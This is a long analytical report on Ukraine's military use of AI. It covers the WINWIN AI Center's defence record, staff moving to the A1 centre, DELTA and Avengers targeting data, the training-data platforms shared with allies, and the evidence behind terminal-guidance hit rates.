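# AI in Ukraine's defence and the role of the WINWIN AI Center

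## How civilian AI work was connected to the military

Ukraine has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022, and small unmanned aircraft now do much of the scouting and killing on both sides. Hunder (2026) reported in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* that the two armies launch thousands of drones a day along a front of about 1,200 kilometres, and that pilots still fly most of them. Artificial intelligence has entered the war piecemeal, through programs that pick out vehicles in drone video, steer a drone over the last stretch to its target, or sort battlefield data for headquarters. In *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, CSIS attributes the speed of this work to the 2022 invasion, which left the country little choice but to develop new technology fast and try it in combat.

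### Drones, jamming and computer vision

An ordinary attack drone sends its camera's picture to the pilot over one radio signal and receives the pilot's commands over another. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, so the pilot loses the picture or the drone stops receiving commands. This often happens close to the target because the enemy puts jammers there. Jammers can also drown out the satellite signals that a drone uses to work out its position. Soldiers call all of this electronic warfare.

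Computer vision is software that finds objects in images. To train it, people draw a box around each tank or truck in thousands of video frames and label each box. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its own boxes match theirs. It can then mark similar objects in unlabelled video. On a server, it saves analysts from watching hours of footage. On a drone, it can follow an object from frame to frame and steer towards it without a radio link. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence calls this last-mile guidance in *AI-driven army*; the more general term is terminal guidance.

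Russia also carries out long-range attacks on Ukrainian cities with large numbers of Shaheds, propeller-driven drones designed in Iran and now also built in Russia. A Shahed typically flies to coordinates set before launch and explodes on impact, so there is often no pilot's link to jam. Shooting one down with an expensive missile costs more than the drone itself. Ukraine therefore builds interceptor drones, small aircraft that chase a Shahed and destroy it in the air. The Ministry of Defence lists these among the weapons in which AI already helps to find and hit the target.

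### How much a person decides

With a human in the loop, a weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without approval, but a supervisor can stop it if there is time and the link still works. With no human involved after launch, nobody approves individual attacks or can call them off.

Real systems don't always fit these categories neatly. With terminal guidance, a human is in the loop when choosing the target, but can no longer abort the strike if jamming then cuts the link.

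Danylo Tsvok heads the Defense AI Center "A1", the Ministry of Defence's own AI centre. In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026), he described the Ukrainian approach as human in the loop, meaning that AI recommends and a person makes the final decision. He allowed for exceptions, such as a gun turret covering a direction from which only the enemy can come. He said the turret can work alone if the operators are certain that no friendly troops are in the area, but where civilians may be present, the risk has to be managed first. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, CSIS also found that human oversight was still critical in decisions to attack, and described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration.

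### Who does what

The Ministry of Digital Transformation is a civilian ministry. Its best-known product is Diia, the app and web portal Ukrainians use to show their documents and apply for state services. Mykhailo Fedorov ran the ministry from 2019 until January 2026.

The Ministry of Defence owns the main military software. Its innovation centre built DELTA, the shared live map of friendly and enemy positions, and Avengers, which marks enemy equipment in video. The ministry also controls access to much of the training data. Компьютерное Обозрение reported in *Українські оборонні компанії тренують власний АІ на платформі Avengers Labs* that the ministry gave Ukrainian arms companies access to Avengers Labs, where they train models for unmanned systems on real battlefield data.

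The government set up Brave1 in April 2023, with the digital and defence ministries among its founders, because many of the new drone makers were small firms with no route into military procurement. A company submits a product, and military and technical experts review it. Brave1 can then offer a grant, help with testing and an introduction to combat units. It also runs an online catalogue, Brave1 Market, where units can order equipment, partly with points earned for confirmed strikes. Tsvok told LB.ua that the state supports manufacturers through Brave1, and that companies get their datasets mainly from Avengers or the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment for training and testing models. According to Hunder, the Dataroom is also meant for sharing battlefield data with allied countries.

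Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation has kept a connection to Brave1 through Oleksandr Bornyakov, who was a deputy minister there for many years. In October 2026, the ministry's site *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* listed him as chair of Brave1's supervisory board.

The WINWIN AI Center of Excellence is newer and belongs wholly to the digital ministry. It opened in February 2025 and is named after WINWIN, Ukraine's innovation strategy up to 2030. According to Digital State UA's *WINWIN AI Center of Excellence launched in Ukraine*, the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and Deloitte UK supported its development. The center was meant to work as an incubator. Its staff would gather requests from public bodies, build or commission AI tools, test them and hand them over.

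### The WINWIN AI Center's defence record

The WINWIN AI Center's plans included defence from the start. Digital State UA's launch notice put the public sector and defence first among the center's areas of work. In April 2025, *Ministry of Digital presented analytics of AI sectoral direction within WINWIN* (2025) described the center as one that "creates AI products for the public sector and defense". Bornyakov said there that Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation was starting with the state and defence and would move on to other fields later. On the center's page, *WINWIN AI Center of Excellence*, the ministry also set a goal of bringing AI into the defence sector "to secure Ukraine's victory on the battlefield and in cyberspace".

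All ten products on that same page are civilian. Four are finished, three are in pilot use and three are in development. They include the assistant on the Diia portal, two chatbots, and tools for drafting legislation, working with registry records, checking job applicants' CVs and handling the paperwork of joining the European Union. The page lists "DefenceTech" as a focus area, along with AgroTech and MedTech, but links no product to it. It says the center consists of a chief executive, a technical director, an internal research and development team and the ministry's AI unit, but doesn't give the number of staff, so it is hard to judge how much defence work the center could have taken on.

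Its reported first-year results were also civilian. In *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation reported that more than 200,000 people had used AI-based state services, that an AI consultant had resolved over 90% of support requests across more than 165 Diia services, and that AI tools had cut hiring time by 45%. The ministry mentioned defence twice, both times as a future user. A national large language model (a text-generating system trained with more Ukrainian material) is meant to improve AI products for defence, government, education and business, and a computing facility called the AI Factory is meant to serve defence, science and business. In February 2026, the ministry said it would present both projects later that year.

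Setting the center beside the other institutions makes the gap plain.

| Institution | Defence AI systems publicly credited to it |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence's innovation centre | DELTA, Avengers |
| Brave1 and its partners | Brave1 Dataroom, built with the US company Palantir |
| A1 | SPECTR, a planning platform in testing in September 2026 |
| WINWIN AI Center | None in its product list or first-year report |

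*Defense AI Center "A1"*, in which Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced A1's leaders, is one piece of evidence on the other side. It states that Tsvok worked on defence AI solutions "in parallel" while running the WINWIN AI Center. Fedorov said much the same of Tsvok and of Dmytro Ovcharenko, the center's technical director. Neither statement names a product, a military unit that used one, or a date. "In parallel" could equally mean a classified project inside the center or advice that two well-connected officials gave to other people's projects.

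Most likely, the WINWIN AI Center had a real mandate for defence and did some preparatory work, but produced no military system of its own. Secrecy might explain why no such system has been reported. Tsvok told LB.ua in June 2026 that it was too early to disclose exactly what A1 was working on, and a civilian center would have similar reasons to withhold details. But Ukraine has publicised DELTA, Avengers, the Dataroom and SPECTR without revealing their inner workings, so a finished WINWIN product in regular military use would probably have been named by now. In the same interview, Tsvok discussed the bodies that handle military data and help manufacturers, but did not mention the center he had recently led. This is weak evidence, since nobody asked him about it, but it is consistent with the center having produced no military system.

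### The moves of 2026

The WINWIN AI Center's demonstrable contribution to the military was its leadership. Fedorov became defence minister on 14 January 2026, and Bornyakov stood in for him at the digital ministry. In March the Ministry of Defence founded A1. In *Ministry of Defence launches first AI center of excellence*, the ministry presented A1 as the first of several military technology centres, with others to follow for drones, artillery and longer-range strikes. A1's four tasks were to analyse combat data, forecast enemy actions, develop autonomous systems and create new command tools.

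Tsvok became A1's chief executive and Ovcharenko its technical director, so the top two people at the WINWIN AI Center took the same jobs at its military counterpart. The British government supported A1 as well. Fedorov cited Ukraine's rise of 13 places in a global AI ranking under the two men as evidence that they were qualified. That ranking, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, measures how well governments use AI in public administration. The rise is some evidence that the two men can get a bureaucracy to adopt software, which is a valuable skill in a defence ministry, but it is not evidence of expertise in weapons.

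Besides its coordinating role, A1 has its own developers and a research division, Tsvok told LB.ua, and combat units test what they make. In *Artificial intelligence in warfare*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence put battlefield systems first among A1's tasks, including AI for drones and ground robots that have to work under jamming or without satellite navigation. It then listed AI agents for procurement, financial audits and recruitment, followed by simulation environments in which arms makers can design and test weapons.

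It is less clear how A1's success will be measured. Tsvok said the overall military objective was to "eliminate" 50,000 Russian personnel a month, and that AI should be judged by how much faster and more accurate it makes strikes. He added that A1 and the units were still working out how to measure this across the whole process.

Fedorov lost his post on 16 July 2026, during a change of government. *Ukraine Cabinet Crisis Live* (Chiu, 2026) described the dismissal as a surprise. Yevhenii Khmara became acting minister the next day, as bigmir)net reported in *Рада призначила Хмару міністром оборони* (2026). Khmara was a major general in the SBU, Ukraine's security service. He had served in its special operations centre for more than 15 years and had most recently been the service's acting head. Parliament confirmed him on 19 August, with 312 votes according to Радио Свобода, in *Верховная рада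 назначила Евгения Хмару министром обороны Украины*.

Also on 16 July, parliament made Oksana Ferchuk minister of digital transformation. She moved in the opposite direction, from the Ministry of Defence to the digital ministry, and her appointment attracted less attention abroad. She had started at the Ministry of Defence in 2022 as an adviser on digital and logistics projects and had spent the past year as deputy minister for digital transformation. Економічна правда, in *Кінець епохи Мінцифри*, pointed out that she was the first head of the digital ministry from outside Fedorov's original team, and asked whether the ministry could keep its influence without his political weight and direct access to the president. In an August interview with her, *Знала Арахамію ще до війни*, Економічна правда reported that she was keeping the existing deputies and strategy.

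A1 continued to operate after its patron, Fedorov, was removed. Two months later, in September, UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces* quoted Tsvok as head of A1 and reported that A1 had three flagship projects under way and that several combat units were testing SPECTR. The Ministry of Defence's undated site for the centre, *DefenseAI center A1*, lists Tsvok as chief executive and Ovcharenko as technical director.

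Roman Kyslyi now runs the WINWIN AI Center. He has a doctorate in technical sciences, worked at Deloitte and Visa, and helps organise a conference on computer processing of Ukrainian. Asked about his plans in a June 2026 interview (Шевченко, *Від цього залежить наше майбутнє*), he spoke of the Ukrainian language model that his predecessors had begun, open data, and the AI Factory, a joint initiative with the chip company NVIDIA. His main argument for Ukrainian systems was that Ukrainian data should stay in Ukraine. The digital ministry still names defence as a priority area for AI, but in its October 2026 overview it says simply that it creates AI products "for the government" through the center.

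### What passed from civilian to military work

The documented link between civilian and military AI work is the movement of staff. Two people left a civilian AI center for a military one, bringing experience of launching AI services inside a slow-moving state. Ferchuk's appointment shows that staff also moved in the other direction, although nothing suggests that she brought military AI projects with her.

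The connection is weaker in computing infrastructure. The AI Factory was supposed to serve defence, and Ovcharenko's teams launched it, so A1 has someone who knows how to build such a facility. But the Ministry of Defence writes on A1's site that the centre is building its own infrastructure for security reasons. UNITED24 Media reported that SPECTR can also run on local machines intended for sensitive data. The military seems to be drawing on civilian expertise while keeping its hardware separate, although a later agreement to share the AI Factory remains possible.

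The national language model could have military uses. Officers write many standard reports, and Tsvok told LB.ua that he wants a "bureaucracy killer" to handle this paperwork for them. A model that handles Ukrainian well and runs inside the country would suit that job. Neither ministry has announced that A1 uses it.

The two centers are perhaps most alike in their personnel work. The WINWIN AI Center has a tool that writes job requirements and evaluates CVs. Hunder reported that under Fedorov, the Ministry of Defence began developing its own AI system for recruitment and personnel. The same people were behind both efforts, so something probably carried over, but no public document says that the military system grew out of the civilian one.

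Company contacts are even harder to trace. Tsvok built partnerships with large technology firms while at the digital ministry, which counts Google, Meta and NVIDIA among its partners. A1 now offers outside companies joint pilots and access to combat data. He told LB.ua that Ukrainian and foreign companies had approached A1, but he did not name any. Foreign firms also have reason to come for Ukraine's combat data and a place to test, so a company's arrival at A1 would not by itself show that Tsvok's earlier contacts had brought it there.

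## From drone video to targets and plans: DELTA, Avengers and the training data

DELTA began outside the Ministry of Defence, with a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka that was using small drones in 2014 to find targets for Ukrainian artillery. Each sighting had to pass through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often moved before anyone could fire. The group created a digital map that everyone could mark and read at once. One of the founders told Méheut and Konovalova (2026) that the army largely resisted it for years and kept to paper maps, in *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front. That changed in 2022, when officers used DELTA to find weak points in the Russian columns advancing on Kyiv. More than 200,000 members of Ukraine's forces were using it by June 2026, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian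 Science to Operational Impact* (2026).

### One video stream, step by step

A reconnaissance drone sends video of the front to its crew, and VEZHA, DELTA's streaming module, passes the same video to other users who have permission to watch. *Borrow What Works* (Andreasen, 2026) describes an operator with thirty live feeds on one dashboard, chosen from a larger pool by unit and area. Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot, saw parts of the system during a six-month posting with Security Assistance Group–Ukraine. His account is first-hand but sympathetic to DELTA, which he wants the US Army to license.

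Avengers scans the connected video feeds in the background and flashes an alert beside a feed when it finds a probable vehicle. A person then looks at the image, labels the object as precisely as the evidence allows, for example as a howitzer or only as "unknown", and publishes it to the map. The marker includes coordinates, a time, an image and the name or handle of whoever reported the object, so a drone crew several kilometres away can open the evidence or message the source directly.

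Méheut and Konovalova watched this happen in an underground command post. Coloured frames on the screens marked what the drones were filming: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces, and orange where the two were hard to tell apart. A red frame appeared around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, a diamond appeared on the map of every unit nearby, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first one missed, and the officer sent the location and the video of the attack to two other units so that they could try.

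After a strike, troops upload video of it to DELTA. According to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026), specialists at Brave1 check the video before the unit receives its points. DELTA also keeps the result with the target's marker. One officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the record of a Russian howitzer, which listed the date it was first sighted, the number of attacks and the units that made them. The next crew can use such records to avoid wasting a drone on a wreck or repeating a failed approach.

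All of this is in daily use, and it has made strikes faster. A battalion chief of staff told the two reporters that it once took at least 20 minutes from the report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds, and now takes three to five. That is one officer's estimate, and most of the gain probably comes from the shared map rather than from AI. Avengers shortens the search for a target, but the officer was timing what happens after a target is reported. Radio calls and approvals used to take up that time, and the shared map removes them.

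### Where errors can enter

Later steps in this sequence do not always catch earlier mistakes. Reviewers can reject a false alarm, but a vehicle that Avengers misses raises no alert, so it goes unnoticed unless someone watching that feed spots it. A good decoy may fool both the software and the reviewer. The orange frames mark a more dangerous case, because a reviewer who guesses wrong could put Ukrainian soldiers on the map as a target.

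An incorrect marker on the map spreads as fast as a correct one, and any marker can go out of date because the vehicle may drive off. In his Modern War Institute article, Andreasen warned that a stale coordinate or a weak identification can send a perfectly working drone to the wrong place. He urged American units to train with stale tracks, duplicate reports, conflicting labels, camouflage, decoys and hacked accounts, but gave no figures for how often these occur in Ukraine.

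Units have a reason to overstate their results because they earn points for them. Brave1 checks video to prevent this, but the published totals do not include the share of claims that the checkers reject.

### What the detection figures count

In *Kateryna Chernohorenko*, a news item named after a deputy minister, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported that Avengers automatically detected 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week in video from drones and fixed cameras. This is the oldest of the well-known figures. CEPA's *The Heart of War* dates the claim to September 2024 and words it as "up to" 12,000. The figure counts detections, and the ministry did not explain how it treated repeats, so a tank filmed by two drones on the same day may have been counted twice.

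A different figure, 70%, has since become the standard description of Avengers, but its wording keeps changing. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (October 2025) gave it as 70% "accuracy for unique units", with an average detection time of 2.2 seconds. Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, which the defence ministry prepared, states that Avengers recognises 70% of enemy vehicles and equipment "in as little as 2.2 seconds", making 2.2 seconds the minimum instead of the average. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* then stated that the software detects 70% "of all enemy targets". Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, dates the ministry's text to 10 August 2026.

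All targets would include infantry, who appear much smaller on video than tanks. A new test on a wider range of targets would be unlikely to give exactly the same result, so the ministry was probably repeating an earlier figure in looser words. It has not described the test behind the figure, including which targets the video contained or how clearly they were visible.

The 70% figure is best read as recall, the share of real targets that the software finds. It does not measure how many alerts are wrong. That requires a second figure, precision, which is the share of alerts that point to a real target.

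Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a batch of video shows 1,000 enemy targets and Avengers finds 700 of them, a recall of 70%. If 90% of its alerts are correct, it raises about 778 alerts, and reviewers have to reject 78. If only half are correct, it raises 1,400, and reviewers have to reject 700. The ministry could truthfully advertise 70% detection in both cases. It does not appear to have published any false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

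The August 2026 announcement also stated that the detection system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. About a month earlier, the ministry had reported in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026) that DELTA as a whole handled more than 75,000 streams a day, or more than 2.25 million over a 30-day month. If both figures count streams in the same way, Avengers examines fewer than one in twenty. The ministry may define a stream differently in the two places, but the figures don't support the idea that AI checks most of Ukraine's drone video.

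### What the strike figures count

DELTA's strike totals are larger and more recent, and they measure something different. When the ministry extended DELTA to all levels of command in 2025, it announced in *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels* that the system helped target more than 2,000 enemy assets a day. Soon afterwards, in *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework*, it reported more than 130,000 targets verified as destroyed or damaged in two months, which is also a little over 2,000 a day. A quarter of those targets were personnel.

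The figure of more than 6,600 a day is for June 2026, when troops logged 200,218 confirmed drone strikes, up from 105,798 in January. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counts strikes on people, vehicles, weapons and shelters, and enemy drones shot down. Averre reported that the monthly total reached 257,264 in October, or about 8,300 a day. He noted that a drone that hits its target does not necessarily destroy it.

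Some of the totals do not match. The ministry's June announcement also mentioned 820,000 reports on strike results over the past year, but if the monthly count of hits rose evenly from January to June, those six months alone would include about 918,000 hits. One report may cover several hits, or the counts may come from different programmes.

In October, bigmir)net's *У DELTA зафіксували понад три млн місій з ураження цілей* (2026) reported that DELTA had recorded more than 3 million strike missions, and that soldiers had entered more than 1.8 million mission results in September alone. Because these figures count missions, they can't be combined with another month's hits to calculate a meaningful success rate. The concentration in September suggests that record-keeping was still spreading. Early in 2026, DELTA gained a module called Mission Control, which replaced two paper reporting forms.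 Each unit that switched to it would have added flights previously recorded only on paper, which may also explain some of the growth in recorded hits.

None of these totals measures AI's contribution, because DELTA records a hit the same way whether Avengers, a drone pilot or a soldier with binoculars found the target. The share of confirmed hits that started with an Avengers alert would be a more useful figure, but the ministry's announcements do not include it.

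### The two training platforms

Ukraine offers labelled combat video to companies through two platforms with similar purposes and confusingly similar descriptions.

Brave1 Dataroom opened in the first half of 2026. The Ukrainian defence ministry's announcement, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, lists its founders as the defence and digital ministries, the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and Palantir, whose data-analysis software the platform runs on. The WINWIN AI Center is not among them. The Dataroom initially focused on one urgent problem, mass Shahed attacks, and its images show aircraft in different weather, at different times of day and through different sensors. More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by June 2026, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Neither announcement specifies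 what Palantir itself may see or keep.

Avengers Labs grew out of DELTA and covers far more kinds of target. The ministry opened it to Ukrainian companies in August 2026.

| | Brave1 Dataroom | Avengers Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shaheds | 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, mostly from DELTA |
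| Operator | Brave1, with Palantir's software | The defence ministry's innovation centre, which also develops DELTA |
| Access | Ukrainian defence developers who pass a security check | Ukrainian companies under licence from the ministry, and partner countries |
| Purpose | Detecting and intercepting enemy drones | Recognising targets on the ground and in the air |

Companies applying to Avengers Labs must have no owners or managers with Russian ties, no business in Russia, no sanctions against them and no operations in occupied territory. A government resolution of March 2026 sets out the full terms. The conditions that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence summarised publicly concern the applicant and do not limit how independently the resulting weapon may act.

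Companies train their models inside the ministry's protected system and then test them there against labelled frames, without receiving the frames. Interfax-Ukraine quoted Prime Minister Yuliia Svyrydenko as saying that arms makers could train models on the ministry's platform without direct access to sensitive databases. This restriction protects soldiers as well as sensitive data, since raw drone footage can reveal a unit's position and methods.

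### Access for Britain and Denmark

Ukraine announced in March 2026 that allies could train drone software on its battlefield data (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). Britain was the first country to join Avengers Labs. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an AI partnership in Kyiv on 24 August. The UK government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, named three British firms already working on pilot projects: Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral.

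The first of these projects combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that guard military bases against protesters as well as spies. Another project concerns low-power chips for drones and robots. A defence source told Rozouvan that Britain was also considering using the Avengers data to identify targets and support decisions.

In September the British defence ministry invited companies to propose uses of the platform, especially for technology that keeps working when communications or satellite navigation fail. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, and that British firms cannot download it. According to Averre, 92 companies applied and 12 were accepted.

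Denmark followed on 18 November with two documents. A letter of intent between the defence ministers covers joint AI projects and a working group to coordinate them. The other document gives the Danish Defence AI Centre access to Avengers Labs. As with Britain, partners work inside the secure environment and never handle the dataset directly, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026).

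### Who owns what a model has learned

Keeping the frames inside the platform does not settle who owns the models trained on them. A trained model is a large set of numbers shaped by the frames, and a partner wants to keep those numbers. *Ukraine* (Denariez, 2026), an essay on who owns the experience of war, examines how one clause in the rules of a British competition decides who will own what machines learn from the war.

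Ukraine has a strong moral claim. Its soldiers filmed the frames in combat, people labelled them by hand, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine considers it virtually impossible for a private company to build a comparable dataset. A model trained on them might earn a foreign firm money for years. The firm can reply that it designed the model and paid the engineers, and that no army will buy a product whose ownership is in doubt.

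So far the public terms seem to favour the partners. Denmark may train "its own models" and use the results in its own defence projects, and a British minister described the August deal as "building our own capabilities". In return, Ukraine gets help from British universities, researchers and technology companies. In their announcements, the two governments did not mention a Ukrainian share in the finished models or a right to use them free of charge, although the contracts may include either. Without a right to free use, Ukraine could have to pay for software trained on its own soldiers' footage.

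### Planning tools

Troops add more than 8 million objects to DELTA's map every month, and headquarters have to work out which of them matter and what to do about them. Tsvok told LB.ua in June 2026 that AI already helps to process large datasets for operational planning. Andreasen observed that soldiers also use ordinary AI tools to translate, summarise documents and draft reports. The specialised planning systems, however, were all still in testing or development in autumn 2026.

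A1's SPECTR is the best known of them. In a report by the news agency UNN, Tsvok called it "an operating system for waging war". Méheut and Konovalova, who saw it in August, described a battlefield chatbot that links into DELTA and other military software. An officer might ask it where Russian infantry had most often tried to cross a particular river that month. According to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Міноборони тестує AI-платформу для аналізу бойових даних та прогнозування дії противника* (2026), SPECTR was still in trials in September and is also supposed to find patterns in combat data, recommend plans and forecast what the enemy may do.

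The Central Research Institute of the Armed Forces is doing similar work to A1. On 22 July it presented Marichka, an assistant for brigades, corps and larger groupings. According to the institute's head, regimental and brigade commanders now work through about 20 documents and spend 6 to 12 hours preparing a decision (Korabelov.info, *A ChatGPT analogue*, 2026). The institute hopes to reduce that to minutes, but Marichka is still in development (Sereda, *The ‘Marichka’ AI system will reduce the time taken to make decisions*). Marichka and SPECTR overlap a good deal, and neither developer has announced a plan to merge them.

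NATO has contributed models too. Talia Beech, a technical adviser at NATO Allied Command Transformation, built one to study where endangered birds gather and in what numbers, then adapted it to Russian movements. It shows their density and direction but does not track individuals. In June, engineers were still integrating it into DELTA with help from a joint NATO-Ukraine analysis and training centre. Ukraine and NATO have also developed models that forecast drone attacks and plan artillery operations, and in October they handed over prototypes for testing, UNN reported in *Україна і НАТО розробили ШІ-моделі* (2026).

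No one has published test results for any of these systems, and reliable results will be harder to get than they were for Avengers. To test a detector like Avengers, people label objects in some video and count how many the software finds. To test a forecast, they have to record it in advance, wait for the outcome, and compare the forecast with what an experienced officer would have predicted from the same map. A commander who acts on the forecast also changes what the enemy does next, so a correct warning can look like a mistake.

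In the longer term, Tsvok wants to connect all these pieces. dev.ua's *Ukraine will create a single AI network for combat management* describes a plan for one AI space that links weapons and analysis from the front line to the command centre. He told LB.ua that commanders at every level would work from a "digital twin" of the battlefield, a constantly updated model that proposes which targets to strike and which weapons to send. Machines would then carry out parts of the plan on their own. He said the hardest technical problem is getting the separate systems to work together. Connecting them would also create a new risk, because a false marker that now misleads nearby crews could then distort the advice given to a whole chain of headquarters.

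## How drones navigate and attack with less human control

Jamming is the main reason Ukraine wants drones that need less steering. Kateryna Bondar describes two kinds of Russian jamming in a March 2025 CSIS study based on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officials. Large transmitters disrupt signals over wide areas, while portable jammers protect one valuable vehicle or position out to about 200 or 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cross that smaller zone in roughly 7 to 11 seconds. The pilot makes the final corrections in those seconds, so a drone that loses its signal then can miss even if it has flown perfectly up to that point.

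The radio link has other weaknesses. Hills and buildings block the signal, Ukraine's own jammers interfere with Ukrainian drones, and commands can lag by two or three seconds, which makes a moving truck hard to hit. Ukraine is also short of soldiers. Bondar found that people could learn to use the self-guiding functions in half an hour to a day, whereas flying a small attack drone by hand takes many hours of practice.

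Besides adding autonomy, units can deal with a fragile link by changing how they connect to the drone. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes a regiment that flies a heavy attack drone called the Zozulia over satellite internet. Its pilots can fly the drone over long distances from a control room anywhere in Ukraine, as long as the connection holds.

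Pilots still fly most drones, but nobody appears to have published a current percentage. The closest figure is from 2024, when Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year. That figure leaves out ordinary drones that were fitted with a guidance module later. It also isn't the share of drones that fly without a pilot, because a person flies most AI-equipped drones until the last kilometre or so.

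In June 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine said it wanted computer vision and AI on 100% of front-line drones "as quickly as possible". It set no deadline and did not say what share of these drones already had the technology. Reaching the target would not by itself remove the pilots, since computer vision may only draw boxes on a pilot's screen. How much control the pilots keep depends on which decisions the software takes over.

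| Function | What the person decides | What the software decides | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellite signals | The target and the route | Where the drone is and how to stay on course | Wide use on long-range drones, less clear on small ones |
| Terminal guidance | Which target to attack and when to hand over control | How to follow the target and steer into it | Wide use, share unpublished |
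| Interceptor drones | Probably the launch and the approval to attack | How to find, chase and hit the enemy drone | Limited use |
| Area search | Where to send the drone and what it may attack | Which individual target to attack | Testing, with one reported combat trial |

### Navigation without satellite signals

A drone can estimate its position using its camera. One method tracks features on the ground from frame to frame and adds up the movement. Small errors accumulate, so the estimate drifts during a long flight. Another method corrects the drift by comparing the view below with satellite images stored on board. An industry representative told CSIS that some of Ukraine's long-range attack drones use stored images this way because they must cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border.

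People still choose what these drones attack. Bondar spoke to an operator of the Lyutyi, a long-range drone reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. Before a mission, the operator received a 15-to-20-page plan, prepared by analysts he did not know, that described the target and set out the flight minute by minute. The Lyutyi could fly parts of the route by itself, but he still flew most of the final approach by hand. Ukrainian officials would not explain how he stayed in contact with the drone at that distance.

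Reconnaissance drones also use this kind of software. In a 2024 demonstration, Ukrainian troops flew a V-BAT, a drone made by the US company Shield AI, about 95 kilometres into contested territory. The software kept the drone on course despite jamming. The drone found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates, and a rocket launcher struck the battery after people decided to fire.

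Camera navigation fails when the camera captures too little usable detail, which can happen in fog, snow or darkness, or when the drone flies too high. The US drone maker Skydio told CSIS that its system at first worked only below 30 metres because the ground showed too few distinct features from higher up. The company later raised the limit to 300 metres. Outdated images may also mislead a drone that navigates by matching them to the ground below. These failures usually result in a lost drone, but one that flies to fixed coordinates could hit the wrong place. Ukraine's defence ministry lists day and night navigation without GPS among the systems in active use at the front, but does not say how many drones have it.

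### Terminal guidance

With terminal guidance, the pilot flies to the target area, finds a target and hands control to software. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed Bondar what the pilot sees. A moving truck appeared on the screen, the pilot flipped a switch, and a red square closed around the truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline as it moved.

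Handing control to onboard software works against jamming because the pilot can do it while the drone is still far from its target. By early 2025, the software could recognise targets from about a kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, so a pilot could lock on before the drone came near a portable jammer. CSIS found that the technology was already in serial production. One company's module cost $50 to $100, and dozens of drone manufacturers had fitted it.

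If the pilot locks on to a decoy or a friendly vehicle, the software will follow it after the handover as closely as it would the right target. Smoke or trees can also hide the target, and the tracker may then steer the drone towards something that looks similar. On VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, the pilot can still make small corrections, but only if the link survives.

Precision is limited too. Operators told Bondar they expect a hit within a "reasonable" radius. A drone will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin, so it may disable the tank without destroying it.

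### What the hit rates rest on

According to the best-known estimate, by Bondar, drones with terminal guidance hit their targets about 70 to 80% of the time, compared with about 10 to 20% for drones without it. Her figures come from interviews with people from several military organisations and companies, who agreed on them. That makes the figures more reliable than a single manufacturer's claim, but nobody measured both kinds of drone under the same conditions.

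CSIS summarises the gain as three to four times, but the ranges allow anything from 3.5 times (20% to 70%) to 8 times (10% to 80%). Bondar's interviewees said that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50% of the time, so reaching 70 to 80% would multiply their hits by only about 1.4 to 2.7. Terminal guidance may therefore help most by making an ordinary pilot nearly as good as an expert.

It is also unclear which flights are counted in the success rate. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, 50 get close enough to lock on, and 75% of those hit, which makes about 38 hits. The unit could accurately report a success rate of 75% per lock or 38% per launch, but it would need the rate per launch to work out how many drones to buy.

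CSIS adds that crews now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is roughly what the percentages imply, so it is not separate confirmation. At a success rate of 12%, a crew needs about eight drones per hit on average, and at 75% it needs between one and two.

Defense One (2026) reported The Fourth Law's claim that its TFL-1 module makes a drone four times more likely to hit its target. The company sells the module, so it has an interest in reporting a high figure.

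Guidance very likely raises hit rates, since it removes a known cause of misses and its users agree that it helps, but the size of the improvement is still uncertain. The Ministry of Defence could probably measure it, because DELTA stores strike results and now also logs missions. A useful comparison would count every launch of the same type of drone, with and without guidance, against similar targets and under similar jamming. Neither the ministry nor an outside researcher appears to have published such a comparison.

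### Interceptors

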